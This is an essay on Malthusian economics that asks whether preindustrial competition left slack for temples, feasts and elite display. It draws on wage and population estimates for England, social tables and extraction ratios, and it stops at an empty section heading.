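# What Preindustrial Malthusian Societies Show About Whether Competition Leaves Slack

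## What is a Malthusian equilibrium, and what does it have to do with slack?

A Malthusian equilibrium is a state in which births equal deaths and income per person does not rise for long, because any gain leads to a larger population. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English curate and economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Many economic historians think that nearly every human society before about 1800 was in or near this state. Farming improved occasionally, but in the long run the improvements fed more people at roughly the same standard of living.

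Malthusian societies also built temples and cathedrals, kept feast days, and supported priests, poets and courtiers who grew no food. If population pressure on resources kept most people poor for thousands of years, why did anything survive that did not help people eat, breed or fight? The puzzle comes from economic history, but some writers on AI have recently taken it up.

Malthus reasoned that population multiplies when nothing holds it back, while the food supply grows only by addition, so some restraint, which he called a check, must always be limiting population. In the 1807 edition of his *Essay on Population*, he describes lack of food as the ultimate check, but the immediate one only during a famine. The immediate checks are customs and diseases, which he sorts into two kinds. Preventive checks, such as late marriage, lower births, and positive checks, such as disease and war, raise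 deaths. A country where people marry late and a country where many die of fever can settle at the same income, even though people's lifespans differ greatly between them.

### Three assumptions

Modern versions of the theory do without Malthus's claims about how fast food and population grow. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms*, needs only three assumptions:

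1. The birth rate, which depends on each society's customs, rises with material living standards.
2. The death rate falls as living standards rise.
3. Living standards fall as population grows.

The third assumption rests on the fact that the supply of land stays fixed as the population grows. Clark imagines a peasant with fifty acres. Working alone, the peasant does best to let cattle fend for themselves and cull them now and then. A second worker makes it possible to keep milk cows, and more workers make it possible to plough and grow grain. With more still, the land can be worked like a garden, hoed and manured by the square yard. Each added worker raises total output, but by less than the one before. Around 1800, an acre in coastal China or Japan could support a family, while England had nearly twenty acres for every farm worker.

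When income is high enough for births to exceed deaths, the population grows, each person has less land to work with, and income falls until births and deaths balance. When income is so low that deaths exceed births, the population shrinks and income rises to the same level. Economists call this level the subsistence income.

Birth and death rates determine the equilibrium income, while technology determines only how many people live on it. Clean streets, peace and public granaries lower the death rate at any given income, so they lead to a larger population and a lower income. Filth and war raise incomes by raising the death rate. Malthus was writing against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who blamed human misery on bad government. By Malthus's logic, better government could not have cured poverty.

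The demographic record fits the idea that births and deaths nearly balanced. A woman can bear twelve or more children, but Clark calculates from world population growth up to 1800 that an average of only 2.005 children per woman survived to adulthood. For England between 1300 and 1800, he gets 2.049.

In a Malthusian economy, the "subsistence" wage is the one at which the population is stable, and it can be well above the edge of starvation. By Clark's account, the English population was stable around both 1400 and 1650, so wages were at subsistence in both periods. Yet an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage was worth about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650. Two pounds a day, or some 2,400 calories, would keep him fit for work, though he also had to feed and clothe a family and buy fuel. CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*, part of an economics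 textbook, shows a similar pattern. Between the 1440s and the 1480s, the population was 2.3 or 2.4 million and wages were around 90 percent of their 1860 level. Between the 1650s and the 1700s, the population was near 5.5 million and wages were mostly between 67 and 76 percent of that level. Plague is the most likely reason for the difference, because when disease kills more people at every income, a population needs a higher income to remain stable.

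Life at equilibrium can still be hard. Clark describes English farm labourers who, around 1800, lived on bread, a little cheese, bacon fat and weak tea, and he thinks they must often have been hungry.

### What happens when productivity doubles

A little algebra makes the mechanism exact. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English productivity from 1250 to 1870, start from an economy that makes its output from land and labour alone. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which works out as

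W = (1 − a) · A · (Z/L)^a

Here W is the wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed quantity of land, L is the number of workers, and a is the weight of land in production. The larger a is, the faster the wage falls as the number of workers grows. The equation expresses only the third of Clark's assumptions; the others concern births and deaths.

In this example, a = 0.5 and there are 100 units of land. At first there are 100 workers and productivity is 2, which gives a wage of 1, equal to the subsistence wage. Then productivity doubles.

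| | Before | Just after | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity (A) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Workers (L) | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Wage (W) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total output | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Income of landowners | 100 | 200 | 400 |

At first the wage doubles too. Births now exceed deaths, and the population grows until the wage is back at 1. That requires (Z/L)^0.5 to fall by half, so land per worker must fall to a quarter of what it was. The economy ends up with four times as many workers, each earning the original wage. CORE Econ gives an example with a smaller improvement, using output per farmer instead of the wage. At first, 1,500 farmers produce 500 kg of grain each. A better technique raises this to 600 kg, and the population then grows to 2,100 farmers who produce 500 kg each.

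The value 0.5 is round but not arbitrary. Bouscasse and his co-authors estimate a from the Black Death by comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s. They get 0.70, at which doubling productivity would eventually multiply the population by about 2.7 instead of four. They add that if labour is a poor substitute for land, the same evidence is consistent with land taking about 46 percent of output. They assume a competitive labour market, which they admit is a strong assumption for medieval England, but the slope would be the same if employers always underpaid by the same proportion. The broad history also seems to fit this relationship. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the English population and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

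The historian Bret Devereaux (2025), in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, grants that the conclusion of such arguments follows from their premises given enough time, but he doubts that there was ever enough time. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, so the world as a whole never reached equilibrium. In particular regions, a plague, an invasion or a new technique tended to arrive before population growth had used up the last gain.

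Part of this disagreement is about words. In the model, population grows slowly when productivity rises slowly. For the wage to hold steady, productivity has to grow at *a* times the rate of population growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that world population growth of 0.6 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500 needed productivity growth of only about 0.4 percent a decade. The rest of the disagreement is about speed. The same study estimates that a population takes more than a hundred years to recover half of a plague-sized loss.

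Clark supposes that a king taxes away a tenth of average income and wastes it on palaces, armies or temples. At first everyone is poorer. In the long run, population shrinks until income after tax is back at subsistence, so the average person is no worse off than before the tax. In the worked example, a tax of a tenth on every wage would eventually reduce the number of workers from 400 to 324, each taking home exactly 1. A neighbouring kingdom with the same land and no temples would still have 400 workers.

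### Slack, and who has it

Slack here means time or resources that people can spend on things that do not help them survive, reproduce or expand, without rivals displacing them as a result. People mostly spend slack on valued ends, which are things they want for their own sake, such as leisure, art, worship, friendship and play.

The term "slack" originally had a looser meaning. Scott Alexander, in *Studies On Slack* (2020), credits it to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and uses it to mean the absence of competition. His main example is a planet of eyeless animals that need three separate mutations to evolve an eye. Each mutation increases the food an animal needs by one percent, and none is useful without the other two. Under merciless competition, animals with only the first mutation die out, so eyes never evolve. Weaker competition lets some animals with incomplete eyes survive long enough to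 have descendants with complete eyes, which then outcompete all the others. A later essay, *another look at slack*, defends Mowshowitz's own definition, the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. It adds that removing a constraint can leave people with less slack if they must then use what they have to compete.

Slack in Alexander's sense eventually helps its holder compete, and the definition used here deliberately excludes anything that does. If a festival makes a village fight better, the festival is closer to military training, and its survival is no evidence that competition tolerates things that don't help. This makes slack harder to identify in the historical record, since someone can always suggest a hidden use for a cathedral.

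The average person has slack if the subsistence income is above what it takes to stay alive and fit for work. The English labourer of 1400 seems to have had some. The three assumptions don't explain why people didn't use this surplus to raise more children, because they treat a society's customs about marriage and childbearing as fixed, and the surplus depends on those customs. If customs competed, so that families who spent less on feasts and raised another child left more descendants, the subsistence income could fall over the generations towards the physical minimum.

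Landowners, by contrast, have slack for as long as they hold their land. In the table, their income quadruples while the wage returns to its starting level. Economists call this income rent, meaning income that the owner of a resource receives because the resource is scarce. Clark points out that rents spread evenly over the whole population would mostly turn into more people, whereas a small elite that keeps them can live in luxury while leaving everyone else little or no worse off.

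A society also has temporary slack when its population has not yet caught up with its productivity. Workers in the middle column of the table earn twice what they need to replace themselves, and their children also earn more than they need, though by a smaller margin. This slack exists because population takes time to grow, so it doesn't depend on special customs or property. If good luck came often enough, a society might have some of it in most centuries.

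### Two inferences from the same history

People have drawn opposite lessons from this. One is that competition removes whatever does not help in competing. Alexander argues that no individual can choose to compete less hard, because anyone who did would lose out to those who had not; the frugal family outbreeds the festive one, and the kingdom with 400 workers overruns the kingdom with 324. The other lesson is that this argument must be missing something, because the poorest and most crowded societies on record went on building temples and keeping feast days. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a short essay on the dispute, reports that Alexander considers Malthusian outcomes inevitable with few exceptions, while Mowshowitz replies that the worst of them have not happened, that luck does not explain this, and that perfect competition does not exist in the real world. Devereaux suggests that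 the first argument might be missing comforts that have little to do with births or deaths. Two populations can each live on 3,000 calories a day while only one of them has tiled roofs, good pottery and water from an aqueduct.

We can't choose between these inferences just by noting that temples existed, because the model allows for temples. It would help to know how much time and output went to valued ends, and whether ordinary people had a share or only landowners did. If competition removes whatever is useless, the fraction of time and output going to these ends should be small in old, crowded societies and shrink the longer they stay crowded. Whatever remains should have produced enough loyalty, health or soldiers to make up for the resources it used. If the second inference is right, the fraction should be large and stay large for centuries after population has caught up. The people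 who devoted the most to these ends should not have lost their land to people who devoted less, or left fewer surviving children than they did.

A third possibility, between the other two, is that competition was reducing slack all along, but too slowly to have eliminated it. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, by Devereaux's rough chronology, and large states are younger than that. If so, the feasts and temples would show that slack existed but would be poor evidence that it lasts. How long it lasts would depend largely on how quickly families and kingdoms with less slack replaced those with more.

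## How close to subsistence did people live before 1800?

If the Malthusian account is right, a region with better tools or more fertile soil than its neighbours should have held more people, but those people should have been no richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* by comparing countries at dates between the year 1 and 1500.

Ashraf and Galor studied how technology and land productivity affected population density and income per person. Because a crowded population might adopt better techniques out of need, they looked for differences in technology that crowding could not have caused. They used the date at which each region took up farming. Regions that began thousands of years earlier still tended to have more advanced techniques, and the date depended partly on which wild plants and animals happened to live nearby. For land productivity,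 they used differences in soil and climate. Better technology and better land were both associated with significantly denser populations, but neither had a detectable effect on income per person.

This result concerns the very long run, because a head start of thousands of years gives population time to catch up. People could still have kept the benefit of an invention for two or three centuries, and disease or marriage customs could still have caused large differences in income.

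The data are also weak. Like most economists who compare the whole preindustrial world, Ashraf and Galor took their population figures from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane objects in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that for most countries the figures before 1500 are "little more than guesses". McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. If they assumed that advanced farming meant many people, their assumption created some of the correlation. The finding about income rests on estimates that cover far fewer countries and are no more reliable, and data that noisy could easily hide a real advantage.

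### Productivity in England before 1600

England has much better records. Bouscasse and colleagues use them to estimate English productivity decade by decade, and they need little more than two series to do it, real wages and population. Taking logarithms of the wage equation and rearranging it gives

ln A = ln W + a · ln L + a constant

Anyone who knows wages, population and a can therefore calculate how productivity changed. If a is 0.7 and population grows by half while wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about a third, because otherwise the extra workers would have pushed wages down. If wages and population both return to where they started, as they had in England by 1630, productivity has not changed.

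Clark had already estimated medieval population from village and manor records, but his method relies on assumptions about how productivity changed, so using his estimates to measure productivity would have been circular. Bouscasse and his co-authors therefore used only an intermediate result of Clark's, the trend in the populations of individual villages and manors, and estimated the rest themselves.

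To estimate *a*, Bouscasse and his co-authors compare the decades on either side of the Black Death, because over longer periods wages and population affect each other. The plague of 1348 reduced the population by 32 percent, by their estimate, for reasons that had little to do with labourers' wages. Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, likewise doubts that the plague would have been much less deadly if Europe had had 10 or 15 percent fewer people. The jump in wages that followed must then have come mostly from the loss of workers. Bouscasse and his co-authors leave out the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level, and lords tried to enforce it. As a check, they also estimate *a* from all six centuries, using a model of how population responds to wages, and get a very similar history of productivity.

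By this method, English productivity growth was zero from 1250 to 1600. The 95 percent range is -1 to 1 percent a decade, and growth at the top of that range would total only about 40 percent over the whole period. Productivity then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800. The date when this growth began is less certain than the stagnation before it. The simplest version of the model gives a 59 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680.

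Real wages still changed a great deal. The real daily wage of an unskilled building worker rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440, then fell for a century and a half from about 1450. Plagues and the recovery from them explain almost all of this rise and fall.

### How long population took to catch up

Wages that take 150 years to fall back do so far more slowly than in the textbook account, where a gain leads people to have more children and soon disappears. Temporary slack lasts longer when population adjusts more slowly.

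A short derivation shows what the speed depends on. Let W* be the subsistence wage and L* the population that goes with it. Let g be the amount by which population growth per decade rises when the logarithm of income rises by 1. Population then grows by g · ln(W/W*) a decade. As long as productivity stays the same, the wage equation gives ln(W/W*) = a · ln(L*/L). Putting the two together, the gap between L and L*, measured in logarithms, shrinks each decade by about a fraction a · g of itself. Half of it is therefore gone after roughly

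half-life = ln 2 / (a · g) decades

The adjustment is slow if people have few extra surviving children when they are better off (a small g) or if the extra children do little to lower wages (a small a).

Bouscasse and colleagues report that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. The midpoint of that range is 4.5 points, and a doubling raises log income by ln 2, or 0.69, so g is about 0.045/0.69 = 0.065. With a = 0.5, the half-life is a little over 21 decades, or about 210 years.

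With these values, if a plague killed 32 percent of the population and never returned, the wage would rise by 21 percent and the population would start to grow by about 1.25 percent a decade. After 210 years, the population would still be only 82 percent of its size before the plague, and wages would be 10 percent higher than before it.

Published estimates of the half-life for England before the Industrial Revolution vary a good deal. The last column of the table shows what each one implies about births and deaths, using the formula with a = 0.7.

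| Estimate | Half-life (years) | Implied rise in population growth when income doubles (points a decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Anderson (2002) | 107 | 6.4 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, working days vary | 115 | 6.0 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, working days constant | 356 | 1.9 |
| Crafts and Mills (2009) | 431 | 1.6 |

The two middle rows come from the same study and differ mainly in what they assume about work. The 356-year figure assumes that people worked the same number of days a year throughout. The 115-year figure uses estimates by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who think that people worked fewer days after the Black Death and many more from the seventeenth century on. If they are right, yearly income rose by only 70 percent between 1270 and 1440, when population was falling, and rose a good deal in the late eighteenth century, when population was booming. Population then appears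 to follow income more closely than it does if one looks at daily wages alone. (The constant-days estimate of g is 0.03, which works out at about 2 points for a doubling of income, so the "3" in the study's summary is slightly high.)

Lee and Anderson and Crafts and Mills both start in 1540, so the gap between their figures can't come from a difference in starting date. The gap looks smaller in the last column, where the longest and shortest half-lives in the table, about 320 years apart, correspond to responses that differ by less than half a percentage point of population growth a year. Plagues, harvests and wars moved population by far more than that, and modest differences in data or method could easily produce the disagreement. Each estimate is also uncertain. With constant working days, the 95 percent range for g runs from −0.06 to 0.12, so income may have had no effect on population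 growth. With varying days, it runs from 0.05 to 0.14, or a half-life of very roughly 70 to 200 years.

England's population recovered from the plagues between about 1450 and 1630, faster than most of these figures would predict. If England was near equilibrium in 1300, about two-thirds of the gap would have closed in that time with a half-life of 115 years, and less than a third with one of 356 years. Either high wages encouraged population growth more than estimated, or something else helped. Better luck with disease is a plausible explanation, since the study finds that an unusual number of setbacks held population down from the early fourteenth century until about 1500.

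England's population growth after 1750 also supports the shorter half-lives. The population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. The version of the model in which working days vary reproduces most of that growth from the history of wages and working days alone. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because data from the same decades were used to estimate the model. Evidence from outside England is scarcer, but Bouscasse and colleagues cite work by Eric Chaney and Richard Hornbeck on Valencia, where population also adjusted very slowly after Spain expelled the Moriscos (Muslims who had converted to Christianity and their descendants) in 1609.

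All of these estimates put the half-life at more than a century, so a family could live above subsistence for at least three or four generations before population growth brought it back down.

### Golden ages

Plague made survivors richer by reducing the population. Technical progress can also keep wages above subsistence, even while the population is growing.

Suppose that productivity rises by a fraction m every decade. Wages are steady when population grows by m/a a decade, since the extra workers then exactly cancel the gain. But population only grows that fast if people are earning more than the subsistence wage. Setting m/a equal to g · ln(W/W*) gives

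ln(W/W*) = m / (a · g)

Steady productivity growth therefore keeps the wage permanently higher, and the more slowly population responds, the higher the wage is. Using their estimates that allow for varying working days, Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity growth of 3 percent a decade, or about 0.3 percent a year, would eventually double the wage. That is very slow growth by modern standards. Growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually quadruple the wage.

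Wages take a long time to reach these levels. With a half-life of 115 years, two centuries of growth at 3 percent a decade would raise wages by around 60 percent. If growth then stopped, wages would still be over 25 percent above subsistence more than a century later. An observer would then see a prosperous country with no technical progress and might well conclude that the Malthusian mechanism was not operating.

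The historian Jack Goldstone calls such episodes efflorescences. Bouscasse and his co-authors list ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch golden age among Goldstone's examples. The calculation shows that these episodes can be consistent with the Malthusian model, though critics have often used them as evidence against it. A region could be richer than its neighbours for several hundred years even while births and deaths were responding to income.

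The model permits a golden age, but that doesn't show that it explains any particular one. The figures for a and g come from England, and nobody has productivity estimates of similar quality for Song China or the Roman Empire. If productivity growth really was zero in England between 1250 and 1600, England had no golden age of this kind in that period. It was prosperous in the fifteenth century because of plague.

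### Were people in 1800 better off than their remote ancestors?

In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark claims that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. He relies partly on skeletons, since people who eat badly as children tend to be shorter as adults, and partly on studies of recent hunter-gatherers. Because his claim compares world averages at two dates, it is consistent with centuries of high wages in between and with prosperous regions at any date, so the evidence on half-lives doesn't contradict it.

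England in 1800 is a harder case. Clark's own series, which he calculates from wages, rents and the return on capital, shows English productivity no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and the economic historian Robert Allen puts the rise in farming alone at 162 percent. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Clark to an error in the best-known version of his series, which created a false drop of about a fifth between 1540 and 1550. Clark later corrected the error. He has also said that the ups and downs in his series imply "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the economy unless they are measurement errors. The later estimates of English productivity seem more believable.

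But higher productivity did not necessarily make workers better off. Between 1730 and 1800, English productivity grew substantially while real wages fell slightly. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to population growth, which lowered the value of an extra worker, as Malthus would have expected. Friedrich Engels thought instead that capitalists had taken the gains. So even if English technology improved for two centuries, a labourer in 1800 may not have gained much from it.

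Stephen Broadberry and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from estimates of output per person in Britain, which go back to 1270 and show slow but steady growth from the start. Daily wages were the same in 1630 as in 1300, but both findings can be right, because output per person also includes the incomes of landlords and merchants and rises when people work more days. If the English were working more days a year by 1700, output per person could have grown much faster than what a day's labour would buy.

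The two teams also disagree about how many people lived in medieval England. Broadberry and colleagues give much lower figures for the early part of the period. Bouscasse and colleagues' results hardly changed when they put these figures into their own model, even though a smaller population in 1300 leaves more later growth for productivity to explain.

Allen compares wages across places and dates by calculating how many baskets of basic goods a labourer could buy with a full year's wages. Each basket contains the cheapest goods that would keep a family alive, mostly grain with a little cloth and fuel. In the eighteenth century, labourers in London and Amsterdam could buy several baskets, while those in cities such as Florence, Delhi and Beijing could buy little more than one. Allen has to assume how many days people worked, and his comparison covers only wage earners, who were a minority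 in much of Asia. Still, differences this large make it hard to speak of a single preindustrial standard of living.

A wage measured in grain also misses the comforts Devereaux has in mind. Ordinary people seem to have had more worked metal, such as tools, over the centuries, and late medieval peasants often seem to have owned more than Roman or early medieval ones. He suggests that some goods became cheaper because more people were making them. A larger population would then be a benefit as well as a burden, which the simple model leaves out. He offers this as an impression from his field and gives no measurements.

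Devereaux's other main objection is that world population never stopped growing and so never reached equilibrium. Population grows by g · ln(W/W*) a decade, so we can use the growth rate to estimate how far income was above subsistence. If people elsewhere responded to income as the English did, the estimated growth of 0.6 percent a decade from 1200 to 1500 required an average income only about 7 percent above subsistence with the higher estimate of g, and 22 percent with the lower one. Devereaux is right that the world was not in equilibrium, but on these figures it was close. The population data are uncertain, so this result is too, and a world average can hide differences between rich and poor regions. The calculation also treats recurring plagues as part of normal conditions, so W* here is the wage at which a population with occasional plagues would hold steady.

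### What an ordinary person had

The evidence for England is good enough to say that a labourer's real daily wage had no lasting upward trend between 1250 and 1600, though it varied widely. A day's pay in the 1440s bought more than two and a half times as much as in the 1270s, and wages took well over a century to fall all the way back.

Whether this counts as living above subsistence depends on how one treats disease. Clark treats the deaths as a lasting feature of the period, which makes the wage of 1400 the subsistence wage. Bouscasse and his co-authors treat plagues as repeated shocks that pushed population below its equilibrium, to which it returned slowly. On both readings, ordinary people had more than they physically needed, but only on the second did they also have more than the population needed to replace itself. The difference matters to the theory, but in either case a labourer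 in 1440 could spend the extra money on meat, ale or a day off.

For most of the rest of the world, nobody knows average income before 1800 well enough to say how far above the physical minimum it was. There is reasonable evidence, though based on poor data, that technology did not make whole countries permanently richer. The stronger claim that almost everyone was always on the edge of hunger has much less support, and wages in fifteenth-century England and eighteenth-century Amsterdam are clear exceptions to it.

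## How much did elites take, and how did they spend it?

In the worked example, doubling productivity eventually raised landowners' income fourfold, to 400, and left wages unchanged. Total output in that economy is A · Z^a · L^(1 − a). Workers receive the share 1 − a and landowners the share a, whatever the population size. With a = 0.5, landowners receive half of total output.

A rent of 400 would hire 400 people at the subsistence wage. The landowners could therefore keep as many servants, soldiers, masons and musicians as there were workers on the land, and pay them enough to replace themselves in the next generation.

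Real elites may have collected less than this, because a doesn't depend on who owns the land. Peasants who own their fields keep the rent themselves.

### Social tables and the limit on inequality

*Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) uses figures from 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947, to estimate what elites received. Most of these figures come from social tables, which list each class in a society with its size and average income. Gregory King's table for England in 1688 has 31 classes, from paupers to lords. *Inequality and growth in the very long run* (Modalsli, 2011) reprints a shorter table for Byzantium around the year 1000. Its third column is the product of the first two.

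| Class | Share of people (%) | Income relative to the average | Share of all income (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 37 | 0.56 | 21 |
| Urban "marginals" | 2 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Farmers | 52 | 0.61 | 32 |
| Workers | 3 | 0.97 | 3 |
| Army | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Traders and skilled craftsmen | 3.5 | 2.90 | 10 |
| Large landowners | 1 | 4.02 | 4 |
| Nobility | 0.5 | 56.31 | 28 |

One person in two hundred belonged to the nobility, and together the nobles received more than a quarter of all income.

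Economists usually summarise such a table with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has everything. A poor society can't get near 1, because everyone outside the elite would starve. Milanovic and his co-authors therefore calculate the highest Gini that would leave everyone alive at each level of average income, and call the resulting curve the inequality possibility frontier. Suppose average income is m times the minimum needed to survive, and everyone outside a tiny elite gets exactly that minimum. The elite then receives (m − 1)/m of all income. Because the elite is tiny and everyone else has the same income, the Gini equals the elite's share, so the highest possible Gini is also (m − 1)/m. It is 0.5 when m = 2 and rises towards 1 as a society gets richer.

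In one example, 100 people each need 10 units of income to survive. If total income is 1,050, one ruler can take 60, and the Gini coefficient is 0.047. If total income rises to 2,000, the ruler can take 1,010, and the Gini coefficient is 0.495.

The extraction ratio is the actual Gini divided by the highest possible Gini. In the worked example, output per worker is 2 and workers need 1, so the highest possible Gini is 0.5. If a handful of families own all the land, the actual Gini is also 0.5, so the extraction ratio is 100 percent.

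That calculation assumes that the subsistence income is the physical minimum. If workers could instead survive on half of what they earn, average income would be four times the minimum and the highest possible Gini would be 0.75. Landowners would still take all the rent, but the extraction ratio would be only 67 percent. A ratio well below 100 percent therefore doesn't show that landowners were restrained.

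### What the figures show

In the 2011 study, extraction ratios average 77 percent and range from 48 percent in Java in 1924 to 113 percent in Mughal India in 1750. New Spain (colonial Mexico and its neighbours), the Maghreb in 1880 and Kenya in 1927 were at or slightly above 100 percent. A ratio above 100 percent means that some people had less than the subsistence minimum, which can't last. Milanovic and colleagues suggest that the data may contain errors, or that poor people may have got through bad years by borrowing and selling what they owned. They classify all four societies with ratios of 100 percent or more as colonies.

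England and Holland were further from the limit. The English ratio fell from 69 percent in 1290 to 55 percent in 1759, then rose to 61 percent in 1801. Holland's was 72 percent in 1732. Its Gini that year was 0.61, well above Mughal India's 0.49, but Holland was further from its limit because average income there was almost seven times the minimum. That left room for both a very rich elite and a comfortable middle class. The Dutch elite probably had more slack than the Mughal elite, despite the lower ratio.

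Milanovic (2024), in *How rich were the rich?*, extended the collection to 53 societies, used newer income data, and estimated the richest one percent's share of total income. His extraction ratios range from 33 percent in Tonkin (northern Vietnam) in 1929 to 89 percent in the Aztec Empire in 1500. They are lower than the earlier study's ratios for every society that appears in both.

| Society | Extraction ratio, 2011 study (%) | Extraction ratio, 2024 study (%) | Income share of the richest 1 percent (%) |
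|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 75 | 50 | 16 |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 94 | 68 | 31 |
| England, 1290 | 69 | 38 | 6 |
| England, 1688 | 57 | 52 | 9 |
| Holland, 1732 | 72 | 67 | 14 |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 113 | 54 | 15 |
| France, 1788 | 76 | 67 | 17 |
| New Spain, 1790 | 106 | 83 | 21 |

Mughal India's figure fell for two reasons. The later study uses a Gini that ignores inequality within classes, which alone would lower the figure from 113 percent to 89. The rest of the fall comes from a higher estimate of average income, which raises the limit.

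The higher incomes are somewhat suspect. For England in 1688, France in 1788, Java in 1924 and Siam in 1929, the two studies give the same Gini, so we can work out how much the income estimates rose. They rose by about 60 percent in all four cases, which looks more like a change in the value of the dollar than new research on four economies. Both studies take incomes from the estimates begun by the economist Angus Maddison and set the survival minimum at 300 dollars a year in 1990 prices. Milanovic describes his incomes as 1990 dollars too, but he uses the 2020 edition of Maddison's data, which is in 2011 dollars. If he did not convert them, his ratios are too low and the older ones are closer to the truth.

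The richest one percent's share of income is a better guide to how much elites had to spend, because it doesn't depend on dollars or on the survival minimum. In the eighteen tables from before 1800, it ranges from 6 percent in medieval England to just over 41 percent in Iraq in 900 and in the Aztec Empire, with a median of about 14 percent.

These shares are much smaller than the half in the model. For England, Bouscasse and colleagues' lower estimate of land's share of output is 46 percent, while the richest one percent received about 6 percent of income in 1290. If both figures are roughly right, most of the rent must have gone to people outside that group. Many landholders were below the top one percent, and tenants whose customary rents were below the market rate would have kept part of the land's value.

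### How far to trust social tables

A social table assigns everyone in a class the same income, so it misses the difference between a farmer with good land and one with bad land. Modalsli corrected for this by assuming a plausible spread of incomes within each class, which raised the Ginis substantially.

Tables with few classes miss even more inequality. *Historical social tables* (Erfurth, Gómez León and colleagues, 2026) merged classes in detailed tables for four European countries around 1900. Reducing Spain's 107 classes to 10 lowered its Gini from 0.47 to 0.35 and moved it from the second most unequal of the four countries to the most equal. The table for Mughal India has only four classes, and the one for New Spain has three. However, *Estimating historical inequality from social tables* (Von Fintel, Links and Green, 2023) found no systematic link between the number of classes and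 measured inequality in 108 tables, although lumping the poorest classes together could make a society look more equal than it was.

In poor societies, the extraction ratio also depends heavily on the survival minimum. Maddison himself preferred a minimum of 400 dollars to one of 300. With the incomes in the 2011 study, moving from 300 to 400 would raise the ratio for Byzantium from 94 percent to an impossible 165 percent, but the ratio for England in 1688 only from 57 to 63 percent. Erfurth and his co-authors warn that researchers may be tempted to choose a minimum that produces the ratio they expect.

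So I would not put much weight on any single ratio. The finding that a very small group often received a tenth or more of all income is much more reliable, because most of the known errors would make the estimated share too low.

### What the rents paid for

Social tables record what each class received but not what it bought. The Byzantine table still gives some indication of military spending. Soldiers received about 1 percent of total income, and the nobility received 28 percent. Weapons, horses and fortresses were additional costs, but the nobles could have paid for all of this several times over. The comparison is rough because Milanovic describes the richest Byzantine class as a civil and military nobility, and part of its income was presumably payment for commanding those soldiers.

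In Norman England, the king rewarded military service with land. After 1066, William I confiscated the estates of the Saxon nobility and gave them to his followers. One of them, Alan Rufus, received land in Cambridgeshire, then a lordship and more land in Yorkshire for helping William suppress Saxon rebellions. The New Republic reports an estimate from Guido Alfani's *As Gods Among Men* that Rufus's estates eventually yielded more than 7 percent of England's national income. That is more than the whole top one percent received in 1290, according to Milanovic. Either English incomes became far less concentrated in two centuries, or at least one of these figures is badly wrong.

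Later rulers' spending on display was more visible, though often smaller than it seems. Louis XIV of France built Versailles and kept a large court there, but his armies, fleets and war debts cost far more than the palace.

Japanese lords had few wars to pay for from the mid-1600s to the mid-1800s. The shoguns required most of them to live in the capital, Edo, roughly every other year, and to leave their wives and heirs there when they went home. Travelling with large retinues and keeping mansions in the city used up much of the lords' revenue. This spending supported many servants, builders and craftsmen. It also helped the shoguns by leaving the lords less money for rebellion.

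### How much of this spending was free?

A lord who must spend his rents on soldiers to keep his land has no slack, however rich he is. The economist Gordon Tullock analysed contests in which each competitor's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. If two equally strong lords compete for a rent of 400, each does best to spend 100. Together they spend half the rent, and the winner's remaining income is slack. With ten lords, each spends only 36, but together they spend 360, or nine-tenths of the rent.

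These numbers depend on the winner taking everything. If land is easier to defend than to seize, or a king punishes private war, lords can keep much more. Still, in the model, rivalry can use up most of the rent even when no lord is foolish or unusually warlike, and how much it uses up depends heavily on the number of rivals.

The Norman Conquest also shows how insecure an elite's position could be. The Saxon nobles lost their estates, but these went on producing rents for their new owners. Conquest moved slack from one elite to another without necessarily reducing it. Competition would reduce slack only if it favoured lords who spent less on comfort, and continued to favour them after they had won.

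Competition for rank could also force elites to spend. A Roman senator needed a fortune of at least a million sesterces. Milanovic calculates that a million would have brought in 50,000 to 60,000 a year. A senator could spend that income freely, but he no longer qualified if his fortune fell below the minimum. Senators also had privileged access to the best government posts, so keeping the rank could pay for itself. In Japan, a lord could not save money by staying at home.

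A good deal of elite display was therefore not slack in the strict sense used here. But people may value a poem for its own sake even if a nobleman commissioned it to outshine his cousin. As long as elites have rents to spend, competition for rank can lead them to pay for art that competition for food would not.

### Whose slack was it?

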